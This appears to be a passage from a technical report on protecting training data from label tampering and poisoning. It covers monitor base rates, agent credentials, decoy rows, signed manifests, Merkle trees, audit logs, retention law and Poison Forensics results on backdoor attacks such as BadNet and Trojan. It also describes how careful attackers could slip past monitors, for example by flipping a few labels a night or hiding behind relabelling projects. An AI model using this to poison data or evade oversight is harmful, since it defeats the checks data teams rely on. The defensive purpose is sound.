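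Other studies make malicious activity more common than it would be in practice. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), which wrongly describes CERT as real company data, uses a subset in which 966 of 76,622 user-days (1.3%) are malicious. *Log2Sig* (2025) uses only 30 users, all known to have behaved abnormally, and adds artificial examples to balance the data. *RedChronos* (2025) limits the harmless CERT samples to fewer than 20,000. It also uses 10,000 real alerts from security software at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, but because these records had already been flagged, they can't be used to measure how often ordinary activity would cause a false alarm.

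CERT's creators generated its normal activity by random sampling. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are much less predictable, so false-alarm rates measured on CERT are probably too low. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that CERT lacks modern records such as chat threads and descriptions of code changes. CERT is also static, whereas the patterns in real logs shift with frequent system updates, as *Chimera* (2025) points out.

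A detector can also score well by recognising people instead of misconduct. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) trained a language model on the logs of workers with no recorded misuse and scored each day's logs by how badly the model predicted them. The AUROC for separating each insider's attack days from the same person's normal days was 0.684, rising to 0.851 when the score covered only behaviour and not profile fields such as department and simulated personality. The usual evaluation barely measures how well a detector separates one person's attack days from their normal days, because 99.5% of its comparisons are between different people.

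### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company logs 50,000 sessions a day and one session in 100 days is malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. If π is the share of malicious sessions, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

P(malicious | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is 1 in 5 million, so the probability that an alarm is true is about 0.02%. In 100 days, the team would get 5,000 false alarms and, most likely, one true one. If 1.3% of sessions were malicious, as in the CERT subset above, about 93% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

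Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.0003% would reduce the 5,000 false alarms to 15. Facade ranked its most suspicious attack event above that threshold, but that was only one event out of 980. Looking at fewer sessions seems more promising.

If only 500 of the 50,000 daily sessions write labels, the team can restrict alarms to those sessions and reduce false alarms to 50 in 100 days. It can also require a label shift in the same data before raising an alarm. Suppose the label monitor flags 80% of attacks and 1% of unchanged data. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the team would get one false alarm every 200 days, but the chance of detecting the attack would fall to 0.99 × 0.80, or 79%.

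The errors probably aren't independent, though. When a team adopts a new annotation guide, annotators may relabel thousands of old examples in one night, which looks unusual in the access log and changes the label shares. Suppose 10 of the 50 false access alarms come from such projects, and the label monitor flags 80% of those 10. Both monitors would then flag eight false alarms from these projects, plus 0.4 on average from the other 40.

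| Alarm requires | False alarms in 100 days | Chance of catching the attack | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual session | 5,000 | 99% | 5,050 |
| Unusual session that writes labels | 50 | 99% | 51 |
| The same, plus a label shift, with independent errors | 0.5 | 79% | 0.6 |
| The same, when 10 false alarms are relabelling projects | 8.4 | 79% | 11 |

The team can register relabelling projects in advance so that they don't raise alarms. An attacker could use such a project as cover, so the team should still check that the new label shares match the predicted shares.

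Both monitors can also miss the same attack. An attacker who flips a few labels a night from an ordinary annotation account is likely to evade both, so the true detection rate for careful attackers could be far below 79%. Alarms restricted to label writes also miss altered pictures and edited code, and alarms that require a label shift miss swaps that leave the number of examples with each label unchanged. A reasonable compromise is to block a training run when both monitors raise an alarm and check a sample of the data when only one does.

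### Shared accounts and AI agents

Baselines work poorly when many jobs share a service account. Suppose 30 jobs each write about 1,000 labels a night, with a standard deviation of 100. If an intruder uses one job's credentials to write 300 more, that job's total is three standard deviations above normal. If all 30 jobs share an account and vary independently, the account's nightly total has a standard deviation of about 550, so the same 300 writes raise it by only about half a standard deviation. Giving each job its own account is a simple improvement that needs no new detector.

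AI agents are harder to monitor because their normal behaviour varies so much. An agent investigating a failed training run might read 40,000 files in an hour, edit a script and then do nothing for a week. Peer comparison is also hard to apply to agents. Facade relies on meetings, managers and code reviews. Kantchelian and colleagues say that how to describe service accounts and AI agents remains an open question.

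Agents often use a person's credentials. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns that no later log can then be used to tell the agent's actions from the person's. The agent's activity also distorts the baseline of what is normal for that person. If an engineer's agent regularly reads thousands of files, an intruder who steals the engineer's password can do the same without looking unusual.

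*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the agent and the person who authorised it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's credentials should be limited in scope and time, and that the agent should not be able to transfer them. These limits make simple rules useful again. If an agent has permission to edit one script for two hours, an attempt to write to a label table is suspicious no matter how varied its other work is.

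Recording the name of the person using an agent matters even when the agent only reads files. US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to The Indian Express. If such a tool reads files under its own account, the storage log will show only the tool unless the log also records who made the request. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the evidence is split when an agent comes from outside the company, as in the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

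### Decoy records

A decoy is a file, credential or record that no legitimate job needs, so any access to it is suspicious. Decoys avoid much of the base-rate problem because normal activity should trigger almost no alarms. *Koney* (2025) describes software that places decoy passwords and documents in a computing cluster and monitors attempts to open them. A data team could do the same with an old-looking label table or a credential that appears to allow edits to the training set.

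Decoys have to be convincing. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that decoys made from templates lack details specific to the organisation, so skilled attackers can recognise them. Backup programs, search indexers and AI agents exploring files can also open decoys and set off false alarms. Exempting their accounts prevents these alarms, but an intruder who takes over the backup account can then open the decoys without triggering an alert.

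A team can also put decoy rows in a real label table. Training jobs would read the whole table, so the alarm should trigger only when these rows are changed, not when they are read. This is useful while annotators are still editing the table, since its overall hash changes constantly. Suppose the team had added 10 decoy trucks before the earlier attack on 48 of 182 truck labels. If the attacker chose 48 of the 192 rows at random, the chance of changing at least one decoy would be about 95%. With only two decoys (184 rows), it would be about 45%.

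The team has to remove the decoy rows before training and keep the list of them away from people who can edit labels. Decoys don't catch annotators who tamper only with the pictures assigned to them, or intruders who already know which rows they want to change.

### Staff privacy

Access monitoring records what people do at work all day, and most of the people it flags will be innocent. In the example above, the broadest monitor flags 50 innocent sessions a day. Angdembay stresses that an alert isn't evidence of misconduct, since a high score may only mean that a worker differs from the people in the detector's training data. Someone with an unusual role or working hours could therefore face repeated investigations.

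Google responds by limiting Facade to information already visible inside the company and excluding private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing. It also explains the method to employees and checks that certain categories of staff aren't over-represented among the people flagged. These measures address part of the objection, but Facade still maps who works with whom, and employees may reasonably dislike their employer using their meetings to decide whether they look suspicious.

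Protecting training data often requires less personal information than this. A team can learn a lot from writes to labels, manifests and code without reading anyone's email or calendar, and it can define peers by job assignments instead of meetings. In the example, restricting alarms to label writes cut false alarms from 5,000 to 50, which also spares most staff from suspicion. It is less clear whether a team can do without profile fields. Angdembay's detector was better at identifying an insider's attack days when the score excluded these fields, but the model still used them to predict behaviour.

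Even narrow monitoring affects annotators, because their job is to write labels. The team can examine flagged labels without seeing who wrote them, and reveal the name only if the labels are wrong. This protects annotators whose unusual activity was legitimate, but it slows the response when an account is compromised. If an account is changing labels quickly, the team can suspend its write access while someone checks, without accusing its owner.

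## What to record so that an investigation is possible

When a traffic model starts classifying trucks as cars, an investigator has to find out which labels changed, what they were before, when they changed, which identity and job changed them, who approved the change, and which training runs used the new labels. A storage log records only the time and the identity. If the labelling tool overwrites "truck" with "car", nobody can recover the old label.

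### The fields to keep

The table lists the fields that answer each question, with invented entries for one clip.

| Question | Fields to keep | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which example changed? | Example ID, content hash | Clip 4417, hash of the recording |
| From what to what? | Old label, new label, reason | Truck to car, "second review" |
| Who chose the new label? | Annotator or model, tool version, guideline version | Annotator 22, tool 3.1, guide 7 |
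| When? | Time, position in the log | 14 March, 02:13 UTC, entry 90,412 |
| Which identity and job wrote it? | Identity, session, job, code version | Account "label-sync", session 6, job 881, commit a41f |
| Who approved it? | Approver, and the list of changes they approved | Reviewer 5, list of 48 clips |
| Which dataset version contains it? | Versions before and after | Version 12 to version 13 |
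| Which models learned from it? | Training run, dataset version, sampling rule, random seed, checkpoints | Run 57, version 13, seed 2024, ten checkpoints |
| Was there an alarm? | Baseline, threshold, score, decision | Truck z-score −2.4, threshold 3, no alarm |

The record needs separate fields for the annotator who chose the label and the account that wrote it to storage, because they often differ. Annotator 22 may choose "car" in a web form while a service account writes the choice to storage. If the record names only the service account, an investigator can't tell a mistaken annotator from an intruder with the account's password.

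The training-run fields matter because a model may not see every example in its dataset. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the sampling policy and random seeds among the facts to record about each run, along with the code, software environment and hardware. With the seed and the same loading code, an investigator can replay the order of the data. If clip 4417 first appears at step 41,200, the checkpoint from step 40,000 was saved before the model saw it.

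A team should also save the monitor's scores every day, even when there is no alarm, and log every change to its baselines or thresholds as carefully as a change to a label. When someone dismisses an alarm, the team should briefly record who did it and why. Without these records, an investigator can't tell whether the tampering was too small to detect, someone had raised the threshold the week before, or a colleague had dismissed a correct alarm as a holiday effect.

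### Hashes and signed manifests

Anyone who can alter labels may also be able to alter the records about them. Hashes and signatures make such changes detectable.

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes for a file of any length, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A team can turn this into a check on a whole dataset in four steps:

1. Hash every recording.
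2. Write a manifest with one row per example, containing its ID, label and hash.
3. Hash the manifest itself.
4. Sign that last hash with a private key.

Before training, the loading program repeats the first three steps and uses the matching public key to check the signature. The signature is necessary because someone who edits a label could also edit the manifest and recompute its hash, but they can't sign the result without the private key.

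*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this. One signature covers a list of file hashes, and the list can include datasets as well as model weights and configuration files. But the hashes are per file, so if all 9,600 labels of the traffic dataset are in one file, a failed check shows that the file changed but not which labels did. The team still needs its own manifest with a row for each example.

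### A Merkle tree with four records

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into one, called the root, by joining them in pairs. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses two-digit numbers and a simple, insecure joining rule. The rule multiplies the left number by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. In the example, someone changes clip 3's label from "truck" to "car".

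| Part of the tree | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1, truck | 41 | 41 |
| Clip 2, car | 17 | 17 |
| Clip 3, truck, then car | 86 | 25 |
| Clip 4, tram | 58 | 58 |
| Clips 1 and 2 joined | 42 | 42 |
| Clips 3 and 4 joined | 64 | 81 |
| Root | 74 | 93 |

The team signed a root of 74, so a root of 93 fails the check. If the team has kept the original tree, it can find the altered record by working down from the top. The left pair still gives 42, so the change is in the right pair. Clip 4 still gives 58, so the change is in clip 3.

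The tree also lets the team prove to an outsider what one record contained without handing over the dataset. To prove that clip 3 was labeled as a truck in the signed version, the team supplies the original record and the numbers 58 and 42. The outsider hashes the record to get 86, joins 86 with 58 to get 64, and joins 42 with 64 to get 74, which matches the signed root.

A Merkle tree combines record hashes in pairs, round after round, until one hash remains. Proving that a record is in the tree takes one extra hash per round, so a tree of four records needs two. Thirteen rounds can handle up to 8,192 records and fourteen up to 16,384, so a proof for one record among 9,600 takes about 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, compared with about 307,000 bytes to send the hashes of all 9,600. For a team that only checks its own data, a signed manifest works just as well and is simpler.

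Dahme proposes a Merkle tree as a defence against the label flips in the truck experiment. Each record's hash covers its ID, its label, and the hashes of the recording and its spectrogram:

leaf = SHA-256(ID ‖ label ‖ recording hash ‖ spectrogram hash)

The symbol ‖ means joining the fields end to end. The fields need separators or fixed lengths, because otherwise ID 12 with label 3 would give the same text as ID 1 with label 23. The training program computes the root before it loads any data and stops if the root doesn't match the signed one.

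Signing the dataset would let the team detect even a single label flipped afterwards, which no test on label shares can do. It would miss false labels added before signing, such as those from a compromised annotation vendor, which Dahme lists as a possible attacker. Dahme's conclusion that cryptographic controls are the only reliable defence is therefore too strong.

### Append-only logs

A manifest describes one version of a dataset, while a log describes the changes between versions. In an append-only log, people can add entries but not edit or remove them. A simple way to detect violations is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one. If someone later edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501.

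An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 500 onwards. To prevent this, the team can send the latest hash each day to somewhere the administrator can't edit, such as another department or a public log. The administrator can then rewrite at most the current day's entries without leaving a mismatch. Dahme similarly suggests publishing the dataset's root.

Hashes can't reveal an event that nobody logged, but comparing the log with the data can reveal some of them. Suppose version 12 has 182 trucks, and the log for version 13 shows 20 new trucks, five deletions and three trucks relabelled as something else. Version 13 should have 194 trucks. If it has 146, at least 48 changes are missing from the log.

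### Signing revisions and stopping on failure

The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having people sign their revisions. If a team permanently crops or resizes an image, it should store the result as a new entry and document the change. The guidance also recommends checking the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the team should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

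Stopping the run is sensible because an audit takes hours or days, while a model trained on bad data may need retraining from scratch. But the rule will also stop the next run when an engineer fixes a typo in the label file and forgets to sign it, and after a few such stops somebody will want to switch the check off. The team can reduce that temptation by having the approved editing tool sign files automatically. Any override should require a second person and produce its own log entry.

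### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that someone with the key approved these exact bytes, but not that the label is right. The signature is equally valid if an annotator mistakes a large van for a truck or deliberately labels a truck as a car. The NSA notes that content credentials, which are signed metadata recording a file's origin, also don't show whether the content is true. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses Merkle trees to commit to training datasets, cautions that its records don't prove that the training was carried out correctly.

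A stolen key also produces valid signatures. Suppose an intruder steals an annotator's key on 1 March and the team finds out on 20 April. The annotator has signed 12,000 labels, 600 of them since the theft. If the only dates are inside the signed records, the intruder could have backdated changes to February, so all 12,000 labels are in doubt. If every signature also has a position in an append-only log, the team can trust the order of events and recheck only the 600, though it should still look for earlier thefts.

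Short-lived keys limit the damage further, as does requiring a second person to sign large changes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites the case of an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Such an insider may have a valid key, so a signature check helps only if someone else must also approve the change.

### Tools and their measured costs

Several tools extend signatures from single files to whole pipelines. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) generates a signed statement, called an attestation, for each step that changes data or a model. Each attestation contains the hash of its input's attestation, so an investigator can trace a finished model back to its data. Atlas runs the steps in hardware-protected memory, which makes the steps harder for the machines' operator to tamper with. In preliminary tests, which covered only the fine-tuning of two text models,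 it slowed training by less than 8%.

*Attestream* (2026) links records in a similar way for datasets that one organisation supplies to another. Both organisations sign each delivery, and the recipient then registers any model it trains on that delivery, along with the model's predecessor. Because the recipient makes this last record, it would presumably omit any dataset the recipient chose not to declare.

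Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks such attestations before admitting a model or dataset. It can allow the item, block it, or quarantine it until a person reviews what evidence is missing. Quarantine seems useful because much outside data still arrives unsigned. The proposal is a position paper, so there are no results yet on how many harmless items the gate would hold up.

Hashing a large dataset takes time. With ordinary software on the main processor, Gan and Ghodsi found that authentication took 41% of the time spent loading and preparing CIFAR-10 and 76% for a text dataset. Their system, Sentry, runs on the graphics processor and cut these shares to 13% and 5%. It also made the whole preparation stage much faster, so it saved more time than the percentages suggest. Storing a hash and source for every example added 6.5% to the size of CIFAR-10, or about 200 bytes per 3,072-byte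 image. The same 200 bytes would add only 0.1% to a 200-kilobyte photograph.

Sentry adds up the hashes of individual examples instead of building a tree, so the total doesn't depend on the order in which training shuffles them. The method has two drawbacks for label monitoring. As Gan and Ghodsi describe it, the hash covers an image's pixels but not its label, so the check would miss a flipped label. The total is also complete only after one full pass through the dataset, by which time the model has already trained on it. A team could include the label in each hash and run the check before training starts.

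A bill of materials, which in software lists a program's components, is much less detailed. The G7 (2026) has published minimum elements for an AI version. One of the seven groups of fields in the AI version covers datasets, including their identity and provenance (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). The elements include cryptographic hashes, and they supplement ordinary software bills of materials without replacing them (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026). CycloneDX, one format for writing such lists, is already an international standard (OWASP, *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM*, 2026).

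An investigator could learn from a bill of materials that a model used version 13 of the traffic data, but would still need the team's own records to find the 48 changed labels in that version. Sharif has proposed a way to sign whole training corpora, but the proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that may never become a standard.

### How long to keep records

Records have to last longer than the time between tampering and discovery. Suppose someone flips labels in January 2027. The team trains a model on them in May and puts it into service in August. A year later, the team trains a successor on the same data and keeps that model in service until August 2029. If the team allows another year for someone to notice a problem in old decisions, it needs the January records until August 2030, more than three and a half years after the tampering. With six-month retention, the records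 would be gone in July 2027, before the first model went into service.

It therefore makes sense to start the retention period when the last model that depends on the data leaves service. This includes models that depend on it indirectly, such as those trained on the answers of a model that used the data. Dahme expects some training data to matter to later models for a decade or more, and warns that future quantum computers could be used to forge today's common signatures. Dahme and the NSA both recommend signature methods designed to resist quantum attacks. An old root in an outside append-only log also gives some protection, because a forger can't easily backdate a new manifest.

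The team also has to keep whatever it needs to read the records, including old public keys, annotation guides and loading code. It should keep replaced recordings and images too, because hashes can't restore them.

Storage is usually affordable if the team is selective about what it records. The table gives estimated storage for a dataset of 10 million images averaging 200 kilobytes each, with 50,000 label changes a day and 12 training runs a year.

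| Record | Assumption | Storage in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes | 1 kilobyte each | 18 GB |
| Manifests | One full copy at 200 bytes a row, then weekly changes | 6 GB |
| Replaced images | 1% of the images | 20 GB |
| Checkpoints | 10 per run, 500 megabytes each | 60 GB |
| Total without reads | | 104 GB |
| Reads of individual images | 100 million per run, 1 kilobyte each | 1,200 GB |

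Without the read entries, the logs take about 5% as much space as the 2-terabyte dataset. The read entries take more than ten times as much space as the rest of the logs. If the team packs 1,000 images into each file, the same runs produce only 1.2 GB of read entries, but the team loses some detail about which images a person opened. It may therefore want to log people's reads by image and training jobs' reads by file.

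Signatures can also take up a lot of storage. One made with ML-DSA-65, the quantum-resistant method that Dahme uses, takes about 3.3 KB, so signing every label change separately would add 60 GB a year. If annotators instead sign one Merkle root at the end of each session, 100 sessions a day would add about 0.1 GB a year. For language models, checkpoints take the most storage. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 120 checkpoints would take about 1.7 TB.

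### Deleting personal data

Privacy law can require a team to delete data that an investigator would like to keep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can often have their personal data erased, and organisations may not keep it longer than they need it. If a team stored names and faces in an append-only log, it could not delete them.

The usual approach is to keep personal data out of the log. The log holds a random ID and a salted hash, which is a hash of the data together with a secret random number. The image, the random number and the person's name go in ordinary storage, where the team can delete them. Without the random number, anyone with a copy of a photograph could compute its hash and look for it in the log. A plain hash of a label is even easier to guess, since with six classes there are only six possibilities to try. Once the team has destroyed the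 random number, nobody can test a guess against the salted hash. The remaining hash may still count as personal data, depending on what else the team holds, so this needs legal advice.

After the deletion, the old root still verifies, and an investigator can see that the example was in version 12 and that annotator 22 changed its label, but nobody can judge whether the change was right. If an example is under suspicion, the team should check its label and record the result before deleting the example. The GDPR allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims. This may cover some investigations, but it is unlikely to cover a permanent archive kept in case an investigation is ever needed.

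Deletion could also hide tampering, because removing 48 truck examples lowers the truck count as much as relabelling them. Each deletion therefore needs its own log entry with the example's ID, its last label, the reason and the approver. Annotators also have privacy rights, so the log can identify them by number, with the list of names stored separately under tighter access.

### What the law requires

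The EU AI Act's record-keeping rules mostly concern finished systems in use. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and to help monitor the system after it goes on the market. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what the logs must contain, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention records of who read or changed the training data.

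A separate article of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, subject to other law, including data protection. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, notes that providers must keep technical documentation for ten years. That documentation must describe where the training data came from and how people labelled it, so it covers more of the pipeline than the logs do. However, a description of the labelling procedure does not record the history of each label.

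appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide, observes that the Act doesn't specify which data to log. It recommends unique IDs for datasets and training runs, so that a provider can trace unwanted behaviour back to the data. This is good practice, and a regulator might welcome it, but it is the guide's interpretation of Article 12.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the articles on logging and retention without otherwise changing them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay does not cover duties for general-purpose models, which include documenting training data.

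One provision in the amendment covers access to training data. If a team uses sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, it must control and document access to that data. It must also delete the data when the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The provision doesn't cover ordinary labels.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against data poisoning. A provider might well use access logs to show that it has this protection, but the law doesn't prescribe them. Under the amendment, a system that meets certain conditions in the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain data and documents that the office needs to assess compliance,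 but such an order can't recover logs that a company has already deleted.

In the United States, the NSA guidance and the G7 elements are recommendations, and there appears to be no general federal duty to log access to training data. Some sectors have their own rules. Hospitals and insurers, for example, must record activity in systems that contain electronic health information, which would include systems holding a training set built from patient records. In both the EU and the US, a legal duty to record access is therefore more likely to apply because the data is sensitive than because it is used for training. A team could meet its legal duties and still lack the records to identify who changed 48 truck labels.

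### A reconstruction drill

The best way to find gaps in the records is to try using them. The team picks a training run that is at least a year old, draws one of its examples at random, and asks someone who didn't build the pipeline to reconstruct the example's history. For clip 4417 in run 57, that person would:

1. Find the dataset version that run 57 used and verify its signature with the public key from that time.
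2. Retrieve the recording, hash it, and compare the result with the manifest.
3. List every label the clip has had, with the annotator, guideline version, identity, job and approver for each change.
4. Run the old loading code to check what the model received and at which step.
5. List every other run and model that used the clip.
6. Look up the monitor's scores and any dismissed alarms for the days on which the label changed.

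Each step should end with a document or file, because a colleague's memory won't be available in five years. The team should note how long each step took and where the person doing it had to ask for help. If a guideline version is missing, the team can easily start recording it for future data. If the old loading code no longer runs, the team may need to archive its whole software environment.

Checking one example reveals little about the records as a whole. If 10% of histories have a gap, a drill with 20 examples has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If all 20 are complete, the true share with gaps could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Many randomly drawn examples will have labels that never changed, so the team should draw about half of the 20 from examples whose labels did. It is also worth including one example the team has deleted for privacy reasons and one whose annotator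 has since left.

A harder version tests whether the log is complete. One person uses ordinary credentials to change a few labels in a copy of the pipeline and records the changes in a sealed note. A month later, a colleague who knows only that the truck count looks low tries to work out from the log which labels changed and who changed them, then checks the answer against the note.

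## Tracing an alarm or a bad model back to its cause

An investigation can start from an alarm about the labels or from a model that gives wrong answers. After an alarm, the team knows roughly which data changed and has to find out why, but if it starts from the model's wrong answers, it may not know whether the training data is to blame.

### The order of work

After a label alarm, a sensible order is:

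1. Freeze the evidence. Copy the dataset versions from before and after the change, the logs, the monitor's scores and the code that ran. Suspend automatic deletion, and pause any training run that would use the data.
2. Compare the versions to get a list of the examples that changed.
3. Group those examples by source, annotator and job to see where the change is concentrated.
4. Test innocent explanations.
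5. Look at which identities made the change.

The team freezes the evidence first because ordinary work destroys it. A nightly job may overwrite the label table, or an engineer may fix the fault before anyone has recorded it. The team leaves identities until last because it can't tell which log entries matter until it knows which write did the damage. People with a name in mind also tend to read ambiguous records as evidence against that person. The exception is an account still changing labels, which should lose its write access at once.

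*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar order for machine-learning systems in use. An engineer first asks which subsystem a shift came from, then which component inside that subsystem, and finally whether a change in the outside world explains the shift. At each stage, the engineer uses a map of which quantities depend on which others. If a quantity changed but the quantities it depends on did not, the cause lies in the step between them.

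A team can estimate how much each change contributed by replacing the old values in the calculation with new ones, one at a time. Suppose that 20% of clips came from freight routes, where 10% of vehicles were trucks, and 80% came from shopping streets, where 1% were. The overall truck share was 2.8%. In the new batch, only 15% of clips come from freight routes, and only 8% of the vehicles there are labelled as trucks. The shopping-street rate is unchanged, so the overall share falls to 2.05%. Changing the mix of sites first and the freight rate second attributes 0.45 percentage points of the fall to the mix and 0.30 to the rate. In the opposite order, the mix accounts for 0.35 and the rate for 0.40. The averages, called Shapley values, are 0.40 for the mix and 0.35 for the rate. The team therefore has to explain both why a smaller share of clips came from freight routes and why annotators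 labelled a smaller share of the vehicles there as trucks.

Leest and colleagues propose the maps along with a research agenda, but have not yet evaluated them. They acknowledge that the scores may be spread over many quantities, in which case the team has to investigate several possible causes at once.

Testing innocent explanations usually requires records from outside the dataset. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose monitor detects a sudden drop in page visits from younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers might have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale might have changed how younger people shop, which calls for retraining the model. A change in the data format might have corrupted the input, which calls for repairing the pipeline. The alert looks the same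 in all three cases, so the engineer needs the campaign calendar, market news and the pipeline's error logs to tell them apart.

### An invented case: the missing trucks

In this invented example, a traffic project receives 1,000 labelled clips a day from each of 20 sources, and 2.7% of the labels are normally "truck". On Thursday morning, the monitor reports 437 truck labels in the new data, 4.5 standard deviations below the expected 540.

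The team copies the data and logs, pauses the weekend's training run, and compares the stored label table with the labelling tool's log. Annotators marked 541 clips as trucks in the tool, but the table lists 104 of those clips as cars. Quiet freight traffic or a careless annotator would have lowered the tool's count too, so the comparison rules out both and shows that something changed the labels after the annotators had finished.

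Grouping the 104 clips by annotator, source and import job narrows the search. The clips are spread across 12 annotators, roughly in proportion to how many clips each one labelled overall, so no individual stands out. They all come from the same four sources, which no longer have any clips labelled as trucks. A single import job, run 902, wrote the labels on all 104 clips.

The team finds no new annotation guide or registered relabelling project, but it finds that the four sources upgraded their labelling tool on Wednesday. The new version exports the word "lorry" where the old one exported "truck", and the import job turns any unrecognized word into "car", the most common class. When an engineer reruns the job's code on the saved export, the result has 437 trucks, and the same 104 clips are changed.

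The rerun shows that the code caused the change, but somebody could have written that code to cause it. The revision history makes this unlikely, because the line that handles unknown words has been unchanged since it was written two years ago. The team can correct the labels and make the job stop when it encounters an unknown word, without investigating anyone.

### The same alarm after tampering

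In a variant of the case, the tool again has 541 trucks and the stored table 437. This time the altered clips come from all 20 sources, were all recorded between midnight and 5 a.m., and include 104 of the day's 110 night-time trucks. A faulty job could in principle treat night clips differently, so the pattern alone doesn't prove tampering.

The engineer reruns the job and gets 541 trucks. The output's hash matches the one run 902 recorded when it finished, so the job ran correctly and the labels changed afterwards. The storage log contains a second write to the table, at 02:13, under the job's service account but with no job number.

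| Record | Faulty job | Tampering after the job |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks in the labelling tool | 541 | 541 |
| Trucks in the stored table | 437 | 437 |
| Altered clips | Every truck from four sources | Nearly every night-time truck, all sources |
| Trucks when the job is rerun | 437 | 541 |
| Writes to the table | One, by run 902 | Two, one without a job number |

The label counts are identical, and rerunning the job shows which of the two explanations is right. The team can rerun it only because they kept the tool's export and the job's code version. If a job makes random choices or uses the current time, its output may differ on a rerun for harmless reasons, so the team should first check that they can reproduce an ordinary day's output.

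If an attacker had edited the import job instead of the table, rerunning the job would reproduce the damage, just as it does with an accidental fault. Investigators would then have to tell the two apart from the code's revision history, which shows who made the edit, who reviewed it and what reason they gave.

### From a wrong answer to the training examples

Sometimes no alarm goes off, and the first sign of trouble is a strange answer from a deployed model. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to find the poisoned examples behind such an answer. The method starts from one misclassified input and works back through the whole training set.

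Influence functions score each training example by estimating how the model's answer would change if the model had trained without it. On a CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary backdoor, they achieved less than 69% precision (the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged). On the larger ImageNet, the calculation timed out after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to poisoning being a group effect, in which thousands of examples create the backdoor together and each contributes very little.

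Their method therefore looks for groups it can clear. Write F for the model, x for the misclassified input and y for the wrong answer. The loss ℓ(F(x), y) is low when the model is confident in that wrong answer. Let F⁻ be the model after it has forgotten some group of training examples. The group counts as innocent if

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y)

Forgetting an innocent group leaves the model at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, because removing clean data makes poison a larger share of what remains. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor test, the average loss was 0.09 for the original model (a probability of roughly 91% for the attacker's answer), 0.02 after it forgot an innocent group (roughly 98%), and 6.91 after it forgot the poisoned one (roughly 0.1%).

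To form the groups, the method calculates how the parameters in the model's last layer would have to change for the model to know nothing about each example. "Knowing nothing" means giving every class the same probability. Poisoned examples require similar changes, so a standard clustering algorithm tends to put them together. The procedure is then:

1. Split the examples that are still under suspicion into two clusters.
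2. Make the model forget each cluster in turn. This means briefly training it to give equal probabilities for that cluster while keeping its usual answers for everything else.
3. Clear any cluster that passes the test above.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until no further cluster can be split off and cleared.

The brief training in step 2, called unlearning, saves the cost of retraining the model from scratch for every test.

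Shan and colleagues tried six attacks. In three, the attacker alters images and gives them false labels. The trigger is a yellow square in the BadNet attack, an optimised pattern in the Trojan attack, and a pair of glasses worn by real people in the physical backdoor. The other three are clean-label attacks. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew make barely visible changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. The malware backdoor disguises malicious programs as harmless ones. Each row of the table gives averages over 1,000 wrong answers.

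| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNet | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
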